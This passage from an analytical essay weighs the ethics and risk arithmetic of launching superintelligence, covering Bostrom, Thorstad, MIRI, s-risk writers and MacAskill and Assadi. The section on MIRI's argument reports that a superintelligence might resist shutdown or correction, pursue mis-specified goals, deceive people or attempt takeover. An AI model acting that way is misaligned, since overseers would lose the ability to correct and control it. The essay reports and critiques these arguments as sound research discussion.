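Dividing by 1,400 gives 1 − *x* > 0.029, or *x* < 97.1%. Going ahead has the higher expected value as long as the probability of catastrophe is below this risk cutoff.

The general version allows life to improve in quality as well as length. Let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and *m*₁ the risk after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the value of a year of life in each case. The expected value of life is *q*₀/*m*₀ without a launch and (1 − *x*)*q*₁/*m*₁ with one. Launching is better if

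*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

The fraction is the value of the life people already expect divided by the value of the life they could gain. A longer or better new life makes the fraction smaller and the cutoff higher.

| Years left after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 117 | 65.8% | 82.9% | 96.6% |
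| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The top and bottom rows are Bostrom's. The middle row applies his formula to Amodei's figure of a 150-year lifespan, which would give a 33-year-old 117 more years. If superintelligence added only 20 years and did not make life better, the cutoff would fall to one in three, still far above the risk most people would accept from any other technology.

The top row also assumes that a successful launch gives everyone the full 1,400 years. Suppose instead that a launch that kills nobody has only a 10% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years, and otherwise leaves life expectancy at 40 years. Life expectancy after such a launch then averages 176 years, and the cutoff is 77%. With a 1% chance, the cutoff is 25%.

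Unequal access has the same effect. One reader in the online discussion of Bostrom's paper asked what would happen if only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires lived longer. The average lifespan would hardly change, and the cutoff would drop to about one in 80,000. Amodei is more hopeful about access, and guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years.

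### What Bostrom does and does not claim

In this argument, Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves out "arcane" considerations, such as the possibility that we live in a simulation or the moral status of digital minds, although he thinks they matter. He also says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In his later models, the planner can wait while safety research reduces the risk, and the best plan is often to reach the technology quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

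In the discussion, Bostrom said that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading. The simple model shows only that life expectancy rises at any risk below that level. It leaves out how the benefits are distributed and whether a person's thousandth year is worth as much as the fortieth. He chose the figure of 1,400 "somewhat arbitrarily", to answer opponents of AI who claimed or implied that even modest risks would shorten our lives. He also would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He treats it as one part of a more complex ethics and thinks it useful to work out the parts separately.

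In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" and accuses him of setting up a motte-and-bailey, in which a writer makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to study existing people first, especially since the matching analysis for future generations may come too late or never.

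The accusation is partly fair. Bostrom doesn't hide his restriction, which he states in the title and the abstract. But he also writes, without that restriction, that surgery is the appropriate analogy for superintelligence. In the working paper, he writes that it "becomes clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon, while in the version he posted for discussion, he writes that this "becomes plausible". The second wording is better because the result depends on a medical forecast that nobody can yet check.

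### Future generations and the wish that humanity continue

Anyone who gives future generations as much weight as Bostrom's 2003 paper does will reject the go/no-go test. But people who don't hold an impersonal view could also reject it because they want humanity to continue.

Suppose someone values humanity's survival as much as *F* extra years of their own life. They keep this value if nobody launches superintelligence or if the launch succeeds, and lose it if the launch kills everyone. Launching is then better for them if

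(1 − *x*)(1,400 + *F*) > 40 + *F*, or *x* < 1,360/(1,400 + *F*).

An *F* of 40 lowers the cutoff only from 97% to 94%. An *F* of 1,400 lowers it to 49%, and an *F* of 12,200 lowers it to 10%. An ordinary degree of concern for humanity's future therefore barely changes the result, if the person expects to gain the 1,400 years and values each one equally. If the gain is only 20 years, an *F* of 40 lowers the cutoff from 33% to 20%, and an *F* of 140 lowers it to 10%.

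The same formula covers failures worse than death. One critic in the discussion feared that a near miss could leave most people in inescapable servitude to whoever controlled the AI. If *F* measures how bad that would be, the cutoff also falls to 49% when the failure is bad enough to cancel out the value of 1,400 good years.

A fairly mild concern for future generations would hardly affect a choice between launching AI now and never launching it, but it can justify a decade's delay when waiting is possible. Another reader reran one of Bostrom's timing models for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best launch date for existing people moved from 8 months away to 11 years away, and they would still expect to live about 1,000 years.

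It is harder to say how much people do care. Häggström thinks, without citing a survey, that the average person would reject even a 1% risk of apocalypse as a crazy price for the chance to live to 1,000. The researcher Jan Kulveit objected in the discussion that existing people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting but concern for ageing parents favours speed, so the two may roughly cancel. He thought AI could make the world easier to understand, and he said the wish that the world not end belonged in the analysis of existential risk that he had put off.

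Bostrom argued that governments in practice come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving all possible future people, since they spend far more on present comforts than on nuclear waste or the climate. A critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction. Suppose everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until death. Almost any politician would call this a catastrophe, but there is little wrong with it if only the welfare of existing people counts.

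A survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, cited by another commenter, gives Bostrom some support. When asked in the plainest way, people did not find human extinction uniquely bad. But a different commenter pointed out that societies give almost no priority to extreme longevity either. If people's actual priorities are the standard, the 1,400 years should also count for less.

### Consent

Unlike a patient offered an operation, people could not refuse the launch of transformative AI. Häggström concedes that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent.

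Bostrom answered a similar complaint by separating the analysis from the decision. A patient decides whether to have surgery but still benefits from advice about the odds, and one can likewise study the consequences of a launch without settling who should decide on it. He added that the processes that actually decide will probably be neither morally optimal nor fully legitimate. This is a reasonable defence of the calculation, but it also means that a favourable result does not give any company or government permission to act on it.

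Averaging across the patients also hides conflicts between them. With 1,400 years on offer, the risk cutoff is 99% for someone with 10 years left and 95% for someone with 70, so they nearly agree. If the launch adds only 20 years to each life, the cutoff is 67% for the older person and 22% for the younger one. At a risk of 40%, the older person would gain from a launch and the younger one would lose. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier date. He adds that giving extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice do, would favour speed.

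One reader tested the model with a different bargain, in which 97% of people die for certain and the other 3% live for 1,400 years. The average lifespan is the same as in a gamble with a 97% risk that everyone dies, so the model rates them equally. The bargain is plainly monstrous, even though some of humanity would survive it. Bostrom replied that killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that the bargain creates a terrible inequality between the dead and the living. Both points seem right, but they depend on rights and fairness, which the model leaves out. Anyone who uses them against the bargain has to consider whether they also count against imposing the gamble.

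### Whether medicine would stall without superintelligence

The 40-year figure assumes that medicine makes no great advance on its own. If the average person now alive has a probability *s* of getting the 1,400 years without superintelligence, the baseline rises to 40 + 1,360*s* and the cutoff falls to 97.1% × (1 − *s*). The cutoff is then 87% if *s* is 10%, and 49% if *s* is 50%.

Bostrom models a sudden fall in death rates before launch and finds that it makes longer waits worthwhile. But he never estimates how likely such a fall is over the next 20 to 40 years, so the possibility does not affect his main results. A critic in the discussion noted this and thought it a glaring omission in an argument that relies so heavily on daily deaths. Amodei's forecast raises the same problem. He expects a decade of medical progress with AI to match what human biologists would otherwise achieve in 50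 to 100 years, so by his own account some of today's children could live to see much of that progress without AI.

Readers also asked about cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics, or better still in treatments for ageing, would be a good way to make a later launch optimal. He thought existing cryonic methods had a decent chance of already preserving people well enough, but hardly anyone uses them. Research on ageing had moved slowly, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

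He also mentioned that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could wreck civilisation during the wait, a danger that medicine would not remove. If people could somehow become safe from both ageing and such catastrophes, he wrote, the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious approach to AI. Research into ageing would therefore help existing people whether or not superintelligence arrives, and each success would lower the risk worth taking to reach superintelligence.

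## The case for planning around the worst outcomes

Bostrom's go/no-go test counts only people who already exist. If people who might live later also count, the loss from extinction is far greater than eight billion lives, and gambles that pass the test look reckless. This argument from the lost future is the best-known reason to plan around the worst outcomes. Some writers instead emphasize that extinction is irreversible, and others fear futures worse than extinction. These three arguments are independent of one another and sometimes support different plans.

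### The lives lost to delay

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* opens with what looks like a case for speed. Stars are already burning, and an advanced civilisation could use their energy to support worthwhile lives. Every year before such a civilisation spreads into space therefore costs lives that could have existed. He estimated the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, from three rough figures:

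- The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars.
- A planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform about 10⁴² operations a second.
- Simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second or less.

The supercluster could then run 10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ human minds at once. If each lives for a century, a century's delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ fewer for every second. His more cautious estimate, which counts only biological humans, is still over ten trillion fewer lives for each second of delay.

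The calculation assumes that these lives would be worth living, that the welfare of different people can be added together, and that a life matters just as much if it comes later. Bostrom thought the conclusion would still hold if these assumptions were loosened somewhat. It also doesn't depend on valuing only pleasure, since he would accept a measure that included relationships, character or art.

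### Why safety outweighs speed

Bostrom then turned the argument around. Suppose a successful civilisation would last *T* years and has a probability *p* of coming about. Raising *p* by a small amount Δ adds Δ*T* years of civilisation in expectation, while a delay of *D* years loses about *pD*. Safety is therefore worth the delay if

Δ*T* > *pD*.

Galaxies last for billions of years. If *T* is one billion years, raising the chance of success by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years, even if success was already almost certain. Real delays last years or decades, so Bostrom told utilitarians to make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

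The two moral views differ enormously on how much a ten-year pause must lower the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. Suppose the risk at launch is 20%. On the impersonal view, lowering it by one in 100 million is enough. If only existing people count, the pause must lower it by almost seven percentage points, because about 620 million of them, nearly 8%, would die during the decade at today's rate. This assumes that a successful launch would have given all those people the same long lives as everyone else.

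On the impersonal view, extinction is so bad because it would prevent a future that could be very good. It would be a far greater loss if humanity could otherwise fill a supercluster than if it had only another dull century ahead. The flourishing civilisation among the stars that an accelerationist might promise is therefore a strong reason for caution, unless haste makes that civilisation more likely.

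### Maxipok and Ord's version of the case

Bostrom later condensed this reasoning into a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes and disputes. Under this rule, someone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

Bostrom (2013) illustrated that the rule doesn't depend on a vast future population by assuming that only a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then save an expected hundred million (10⁸) lives.

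Toby Ord made the case for a wider audience in *The Precipice* (2020). As Thorstad reports in *High risk, low reward*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. He put the risk over the next century at about one in ten thousand from natural causes and about one in a thousand from climate change. He attributed much of the rest to engineered pandemics and to AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. Ord compares humanity to a child whose power has outgrown its wisdom. If it acquires virtues such as prudence and patience, it could become safe and enjoy a very long future, so its first task is to survive the present danger.

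Ord's case combines a high risk now with a low risk later. Both parts are necessary, as Thorstad's criticism brings out.

### Thorstad's constant-risk result

Suppose that each century humanity survives has value *v* and carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)^*i*, so the expected value of the future is

*v*[(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

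At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leave later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival brings the value of this century and the expected value of all later ones, which add up to

*v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = *v*/*r*.

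The gain from cutting the risk is therefore

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The risk cancels out because, when *r* is higher, the same proportional cut prevents more extinctions, but each would have destroyed a shorter expected future. Halving a 20% risk is therefore worth as much as halving a 2% risk, and eliminating this century's risk gains one century. By this calculation, cutting the risk from 20% to 19% is worth five years of civilisation, whereas Bostrom valued a one-percentage-point cut at 10 million years.

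Later centuries might be better than ours or contain more people. The table gives the gain, in multiples of this century's value, from cutting this century's risk by a tenth under different assumptions about growth.

| Value of the *n*th century | 20% risk per century | 2% risk | 0.2% risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Constant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Grows with *n* | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Grows with *n*² | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
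| Grows with *n*³ | 60.5 | 73,505 | about 75 million |

We would expect growth roughly with *n*³ if humanity spread in every direction at a steady speed. Even then, a 20% risk per century leaves a gain of about 60 centuries, because civilisation would probably end before most of the growth happened. Surviving this century gains us less if we think every century is more dangerous.

Cutting the risk in every future century does not help much either. Thorstad calculates that, with constant value and a 20% risk, lowering the risk by a tenth in every century gains just over half a century, and lowering it by 90% gains 45 centuries.

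Under these results, the value of reducing existential risk is no longer astronomical, but it is still large. If a century contains about ten billion lives, a measure that cuts this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth about a billion lives. Thorstad allows that reducing existential risk could be very valuable, but he disputes the claim that it is valuable enough to override nearly everything else.

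### The time of perils

Defenders of Bostrom and Ord can reply that risk will not stay constant. Humanity may be passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", after which the risk drops to a low level. Suppose the danger lasts *N* centuries at risk *r*, and each later century carries a much smaller risk *s*. Thorstad shows that cutting this century's risk by *f* then gains

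*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) × *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*.

The first term is the gain during the dangerous period, and it never exceeds *fv*. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future. With *r* at 20% and *f* at 10%, the total gain in centuries is as follows.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
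|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The argument therefore works only if the period of danger is short and the risk afterwards is close to zero. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% chance of death on each day of a weekend with someone who faces it every day for a year. The first person has a 64% chance of surviving the weekend and good reason to spend heavily on protection. The second will almost certainly die before the year ends, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

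Bostrom's calculation fits the most favourable version of this model. If the danger ends after one century and the later risk is one in ten million per century, reducing the risk now by one percentage point adds 100,000 centuries to humanity's expected future, which is the 10 million years Bostrom gives. The dispute is therefore about whether anything could make humanity that safe.

Thorstad considers three ways the risk might fall and finds none convincing. Humanity might grow wiser, as Ord hopes, but the virtues Ord lists would have to reduce risk by a factor of thousands. A united world would care about more people than any single country does, but some countries already contain over 5% of humanity, so unity would multiply their concern by at most twenty. Settlements on other planets would protect us against asteroids, which account for little of the risk, but less against a hostile superintelligence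 or an engineered disease that could travel between planets.

The remaining possibility comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people grow richer, extra consumption benefits them less and they have more to lose, so a society that allocates its resources well shifts them towards safety. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments. But in the model, danger comes from consumption, while most of the feared risks come from technology. Research meant to improve safety can also be dangerous. For example, the ability to deflect asteroids away from Earth could be used to direct one towards it. And countries don't allocate resources well when most of the benefit goes to foreigners and future generations.

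He sets aside the further possibility that AI could end the danger by giving control to a single agency able to manage every later risk. This is a large omission for transformative AI, because if a well-controlled superintelligence could keep humanity safe for millions of years, getting its development right would have almost the value Bostrom claimed. But an agency strong enough to do this might also be impossible to remove if it governed badly, and the result could be a permanent catastrophe.

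A time of perils can affect the calculation even if it is unlikely. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to one in a million per century. That possibility alone makes cutting today's 20% risk by a tenth worth about 160 centuries in expectation. Thorstad's result therefore weakens the argument most for people who are nearly certain that the risk will never become low, or who refuse to base decisions on small probabilities of enormous stakes.

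### Fewer future people than the argument assumes

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, also objects that Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point is a larger reduction than it sounds, because it refers to the total risk over a billion years. Even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving that long requires a risk below about two in a million per century. If today's risk is near 20% per century, it would have to fall by a factor of about 100,000 and stay there, which no present generation can guarantee.

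Thorstad also doubts that all those people would be born. Most estimates of the future population multiply the number of people a planet can support by the length of time it stays habitable. Demographers instead project from birth rates, which are falling almost everywhere. One projection he cites assumes that women will eventually average 1.66 children each, which leaves no more than 20 to 30 billion people still to be born, compared with the quadrillion or more that philosophers had imagined.

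This is a serious objection to the version with only biological humans on Earth. It is weaker against Bostrom's larger estimate, because nobody knows how a population of digital minds would grow, and Thorstad leaves such minds out. Transformative AI could also change how much time and money it takes to raise children, although he notes that washing machines and shorter working hours did not stop birth rates from falling. If the projection is right and digital minds never exist, extinction would still prevent tens of billions of lives, but the best case for avoiding it would resemble the case for avoiding any other huge disaster.

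### Extinction cannot be undone

Irreversibility matters even if the future would not be astronomically large. Extinction permanently ends a society's chance of reaching abundance, while waiting lets it decide later whether to proceed. A society that reaches abundance fifty years late can still enjoy it, though the people who died in the meantime cannot.

An example shows when delay is worthwhile. Suppose an AI design has a 20% chance of killing everyone. Success is worth 100, extinction 0 and carrying on without the design 10, while waiting for test results reduces the value of success to 98. Launching now has an expected value of 80. If the tests would reveal whether the design is fatal, waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 10 = 80.4. If they would reveal nothing and the launch still goes ahead, waiting has an expected value of only 78.4. Irreversibility therefore favours delay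 only if people can use the time to learn something or make the technology safer.

### Catastrophe as the default

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) make the strongest form of this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think that building superintelligence with methods like today's would normally lead to extinction, and they expect a conflict with it to be as one-sided as a chess game against the best modern program. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes loss of control as the default outcome they predict. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. MIRI's *The Problem* sets out the reasoning in steps.

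The paper first argues that AI will not stop at human ability. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can add computing power far more easily than evolution could enlarge the brain. Within about a year, computers went from never having won a match against a professional Go player to beating the best.

They expect superintelligence to pursue goals persistently, because long and difficult projects require a system that keeps finding ways around obstacles. It could do this without feelings or desires, as a chess program does. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running, keeps the same goal and controls more resources, so people who try to switch it off or correct it become obstacles.

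MIRI also argues that a superintelligence's goals will probably be wrong. Developers train a modern AI system until its behaviour looks right instead of writing its goals into it directly, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. Evolution, for example, selected humans for reproducing, and they came to like sugar and fat. These tastes once led people to good food but now lead them to junk food. A superintelligence could likewise pursue something that matched its developers' wishes only under training conditions.

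Not knowing what goal a superintelligence would pursue does not make good and bad outcomes equally likely. *The problem* (2025), a version of the statement posted to the forum LessWrong, argues that humans could not survive in most of the states of the world a superintelligence might try to bring about. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively.

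Some moral views could still favour a launch even on this estimate. At a 90% risk, a launch would pass Bostrom's go/no-go test if it offered 1,400 years of life, but not if it added only 20 ordinary years. The reviewer in *Book Review* is less confident than Yudkowsky and Soares but thinks their thesis is probably true, and agrees that building superintelligence under present conditions would be very unwise.

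### Whether earlier failures can teach enough

Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and correcting it. Yudkowsky argues that this method fails with the first system capable of killing everyone, because people must make that one safe without having tested anything quite like it. In his 2026 essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, he compares the problem to a Mars probe that lost contact after 330 days in space, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Leaked fuel vapours had probably built up during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted, and by then nobody could reach the probe to repair it.

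In the discussion of *Irretrievability*, a reader collected earlier replies to this argument. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote that "we will be able to learn a lot about alignment from experiments". Sam Marks suggested that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are any good at it, and Joe Carlsmith suggested that developers might catch failed attempts to take over. People would survive these failures, which would serve as warnings.

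Yudkowsky's defenders answered that he has never denied this. They argued that the French learned a great deal from the First World War and still lost to Germany in 1940, so the question is whether people will learn enough from weaker systems before they build one that they cannot stop. Another participant replied that this is a question of degree, and that we cannot tell from historical analogies how well lessons from weaker AI will carry over to stronger AI. That seems right. The lost probe shows that competent engineers can fail at a problem of this kind, but not that a failure rate above 90% is likely.

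The purpose of a delay also depends on how much researchers can learn from experiments on weaker systems. If they can learn a lot, a pause just before the dangerous level would be especially useful, since the most relevant systems would then be available to study. Otherwise, a short pause would achieve little, and people would need time to develop a much better theory of how to control AI. MIRI holds the second view and considers safe superintelligence only a distant hope.

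MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* proposes that governments build an "off-switch", the practical ability to halt AI development everywhere. Governments would identify the developers, track the specialised hardware and confine advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites. Building the switch does not commit anyone to using it, so people who think catastrophe is merely possible could also support it. But the switch would give governments a new power over a technology that might turn out to be ordinary.

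### Futures worse than extinction

Preventing extinction makes a future more likely but does not ensure that it is good. Althaus and Gloor use "suffering risk", or s-risk, for the risk of an event that would cause suffering on a cosmically significant scale (*Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016). Such an event need not be an existential catastrophe. If a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals also contained 10²⁵ unhappy ones, humanity would have achieved nearly all its potential, but there would be far more suffering than in all of Earth's history.

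Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, distinguish three outcomes:

- In an astronomical suffering outcome, a fraction of a huge population suffers terribly, and this adds up to more suffering than Earth has ever seen.
- In a net suffering outcome, there is a time when more people have mostly miserable lives than mostly happy ones.
- In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, the miserable lives outnumber the happy ones over the whole of history.

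A classical utilitarian, who gives happiness and suffering equal weight, might accept either of the first two in exchange for much greater happiness elsewhere or later, but would never accept the last.

Hardly anyone would want such futures, so their probability depends on whether they could come about for other reasons. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni distinguishes three kinds of suffering: suffering that is a by-product of other goals, suffering that someone inflicts deliberately, and suffering that arises without anyone's involvement. The suffering in factory farms, for example, is a by-product of people's demand for cheap meat. People slaughtered about 68 billion animals for food in 2012.

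Sotala and Gloor describe how a superintelligence could repeat this pattern on a larger scale. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour effectively, so a system indifferent to suffering might build vast numbers of worker programs that can feel pain. It might also run detailed simulations of people or of evolution for research, and some of the simulated minds could be conscious. Even a superintelligence with utilitarian goals might use suffering workers to colonise space if gentler designs took longer to develop, because it would count every second of delay as an enormous loss. Deliberate harm could come from sadism, or from threats to create suffering in order to extort resources from anyone who cares about it.

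The likelihood of these outcomes depends partly on which computer programs can suffer, which nobody knows. Althaus and Gloor argue that many separate routes make the total risk larger than it seems. Ten independent routes with a 2% chance each would give an 18% chance that at least one occurs. But they accept that some of the same processes might produce happiness by accident, so counting only the routes to suffering can mislead. Technology can also remove suffering that people cause for convenience. For example, meat grown from cells might reduce the suffering of farm animals if it became cheaper than farmed meat.

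### Whether suffering counts for more than happiness

Althaus and Gloor think the future probably contains more happiness than suffering in expectation, but they reject ratios as high as a million to one, which some optimists had given them privately. They also note that most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely and extremely good futures, so the median future may well be worse than the average suggests.

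Whether survival is worth promoting then depends on *k*, the number of units of happiness needed to outweigh one unit of suffering. The future is worth having if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is greater than *k*. If the ratio is 100, a person whose *k* is 10 should want humanity to survive, and a person whose *k* is 1,000 should not, at least by this measure. Althaus and Gloor compare reducing extinction risk to buying tickets in a lottery over all possible futures. People who care most about suffering should put more effort into removing the worst tickets than into buying more.

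People give several reasons for setting *k* above one. Some think helping people who exist matters more than creating new happy people, or that no amount of pleasure can make up for torture. Others, including some Buddhists and Epicureans, think happiness is the absence of suffering. The extreme position is negative utilitarianism, which gives moral weight only or overwhelmingly to reducing suffering.

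One objection in the online discussion *Against negative utilitarianism* is that bad experiences have no obvious special status that stops good ones from outweighing them. A participant replied that it seems plainly wrong to let one person be tortured to create a thousand new blissful people, but admitted to acting as though pleasure could outweigh a pinprick. Both judgements are widely shared, and they are consistent if *k* rises with the severity of the suffering, so that pleasure can outweigh minor pains but not torture. But if nothing can outweigh torture, an empty universe is better than any flourishing civilisation in which a single person is tortured, and few people accept that.

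### Whether pleasure and pain are equally cheap

Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, offers a reason for optimism. An advanced civilisation could build computers that produce as much pleasure as possible from each unit of energy, called "hedonium", or as much pain as possible, called "dolorium". Either would be so much more concentrated than ordinary experience that the amounts of hedonium and dolorium would determine the overall balance of pleasure and pain, even if other minds filled the galaxy.

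Shulman expects hedonium and dolorium to be equally efficient. Evolution made pain seem stronger than pleasure to us because a fatal injury ends an animal's chances of reproducing, while a single act of sex adds only a little to them. A designer who wanted maximum pleasure would not need to copy that imbalance. Since more people would presumably want to create pleasure than pain, even weak benevolence could make the balance strongly positive.

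One reader objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so good states of mind might also be rarer and harder to maintain than bad ones. Shulman replied that this link between pain and disorder is a product of evolution. Knutsson (2017) accepts that beings could feel more pleasure and pain than humans do, but questions whether the two are equal and suggests that the hardware for pain might need fewer resources or be easier to build. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* suggests that if pleasure is mainly relief from unmet needs, contentment may be its upper limit, with no extreme pleasure to match extreme pain.

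Nobody has built either substance, so symmetry is only a reasonable starting assumption. Symmetry in production also doesn't settle the moral exchange rate. If hedonium and dolorium are equally efficient but *k* is 10, the future needs more than ten times as much hedonium as dolorium to be good on balance. Threats could make this harder because, as another reader of Shulman's post pointed out, rivals gain most by threatening to create dolorium in the same futures where powerful groups want to create hedonium.

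### When the two worst cases conflict

Protecting against extinction can make suffering more likely, which is one reason Knutsson (2025) considers the two dangers together in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*. Disaster shelters, for example, would help humanity survive a collapse, but Althaus and Gloor suggest that the rebuilt civilisation might have worse values and more dangerous arms races than ours. A planner worried mainly about suffering might therefore hesitate to build shelters that a planner worried only about extinction would build.

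Stopping AI altogether would not resolve the conflict either. A superintelligence with good goals could prevent cruelty and destructive competition that people might otherwise carry into space, so AI might reduce s-risks as well as cause them. Althaus and Gloor favour "worst-case AI safety", which aims to make the worst failures unlikely even if developers cannot get everything right. They also urge people who care most about suffering to cooperate with those who want humanity to survive, since neither group gains from an AI system indifferent to both concerns.

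## The case for improving the futures in which humanity survives

Humanity could avoid both extinction and vast suffering and still end up with a future far worse than it might have had. A dictator could use AI to stay in power forever, or people could settle space under laws that let them mistreat conscious machines. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that improving the futures in which we survive can be as valuable as making survival more likely. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, had already argued for looking beyond existential risk to other lasting changes in civilisation's course.

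### A safer world that is worse

MacAskill and Assadi imagine a time when advanced bioweapons allow small terrorist groups to kill everyone on Earth. In their example, the risk of extinction this century is 1%, and a strong world government would reduce it to zero. But this government would make the world less diverse and permanently more authoritarian, which would lower the value of civilisation at all future times by 5%.

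If a surviving future without the world government is worth 1, the expected value is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 without it and 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 with it. Under maxipok, the world government is still the better choice, because a 5% loss of value is too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

To separate the two effects, MacAskill and Assadi compare an action *x* with a baseline *b*, in which the planner simply wastes the time or money available. *P_x* is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if the planner does *x*, and *K_x* is the expected value of the future if the planner does *x* and no catastrophe happens. *P_b* and *K_b* are the same quantities for the baseline. If a future after a catastrophe is worth roughly nothing, the gain from *x* is

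*P_x* *K_x* − *P_b* *K_b* = (*P_x* − *P_b*)*K_b* + *P_x*(*K_x* − *K_b*).

The first term on the right, the survival part, is the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The second, the quality part, is the gain from improving the futures in which humanity survives. For the world government, the survival part is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and the quality part is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05, so the total is −0.04.

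The example counts only one century of risk. If the world government would remove a 1% risk in each later century too, it would be the better choice if the danger would otherwise last six centuries or more, since the chance of surviving six centuries at that risk is about 94% (0.99⁶). So Maxipok can give the wrong answer, but whether it does depends on the numbers.

### Why Maxipok needs Dichotomy

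Maxipok would be safe to follow if the quality part were always close to zero. That would be so under what MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy, the claim that possible futures fall into two clusters, one nearly worthless and one extremely good, with very little between them, and that nothing we do can move a future outside the clusters. If differences within each cluster are also small, a permanent 5% loss is almost impossible, *K_x* is always close to *K_b*, and the only way to do much good is to move probability from the bad cluster to the good one.

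Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. They don't seem to, because a dictator with permanent control of the world could want almost anything, and the resulting society could be anywhere from terrible to excellent. But MacAskill and Assadi examine three reasons for believing in Dichotomy, the view that futures do divide this way.

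### Convergence on good values

Bostrom suggested that many civilisations would approach the best course over time once they were good enough. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to gravity, which pulls in any object that comes close enough to a planet. On this view, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would eventually achieve perhaps 90%.

Growing wealth is one reason to expect this. Suppose someone's satisfaction is ln *x* + 0.01*y*, where *x* is spending on themselves and *y* is spending on doing good. An extra unit spent on themselves adds about 1/*x*, while an extra unit spent on doing good always adds 0.01. Once *x* reaches 100, they prefer to spend everything else on doing good. With a fortune of a million, they would spend 99.99% of it on doing good, even though they care about it only weakly.

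MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires don't fade with wealth, such as the wish to live as long as possible or to collect ever more stars. People who each want to be the richest can also compete without limit. People who do spend their fortunes on morality may be wrong about it, for example by building endless temples to their favoured god. A dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid any argument that could change their mind.

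These replies show that convergence is not inevitable, but not how likely it is. People who want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, might come to agree as they share evidence and arguments, but people committed to a particular cause probably would not.

### A ceiling on value

Value may have an upper limit that any decent future comes close to. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people living at peace on a restored Earth or beyond it. Few people would trade this for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of extinction. Their reluctance suggests that the utopia already has a good part of all possible value.

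This supports Dichotomy only if the ceiling is low enough for most surviving civilisations to come near it, but well above the value of today's world. If today's world were already near the ceiling, there would be little to gain from a long future.

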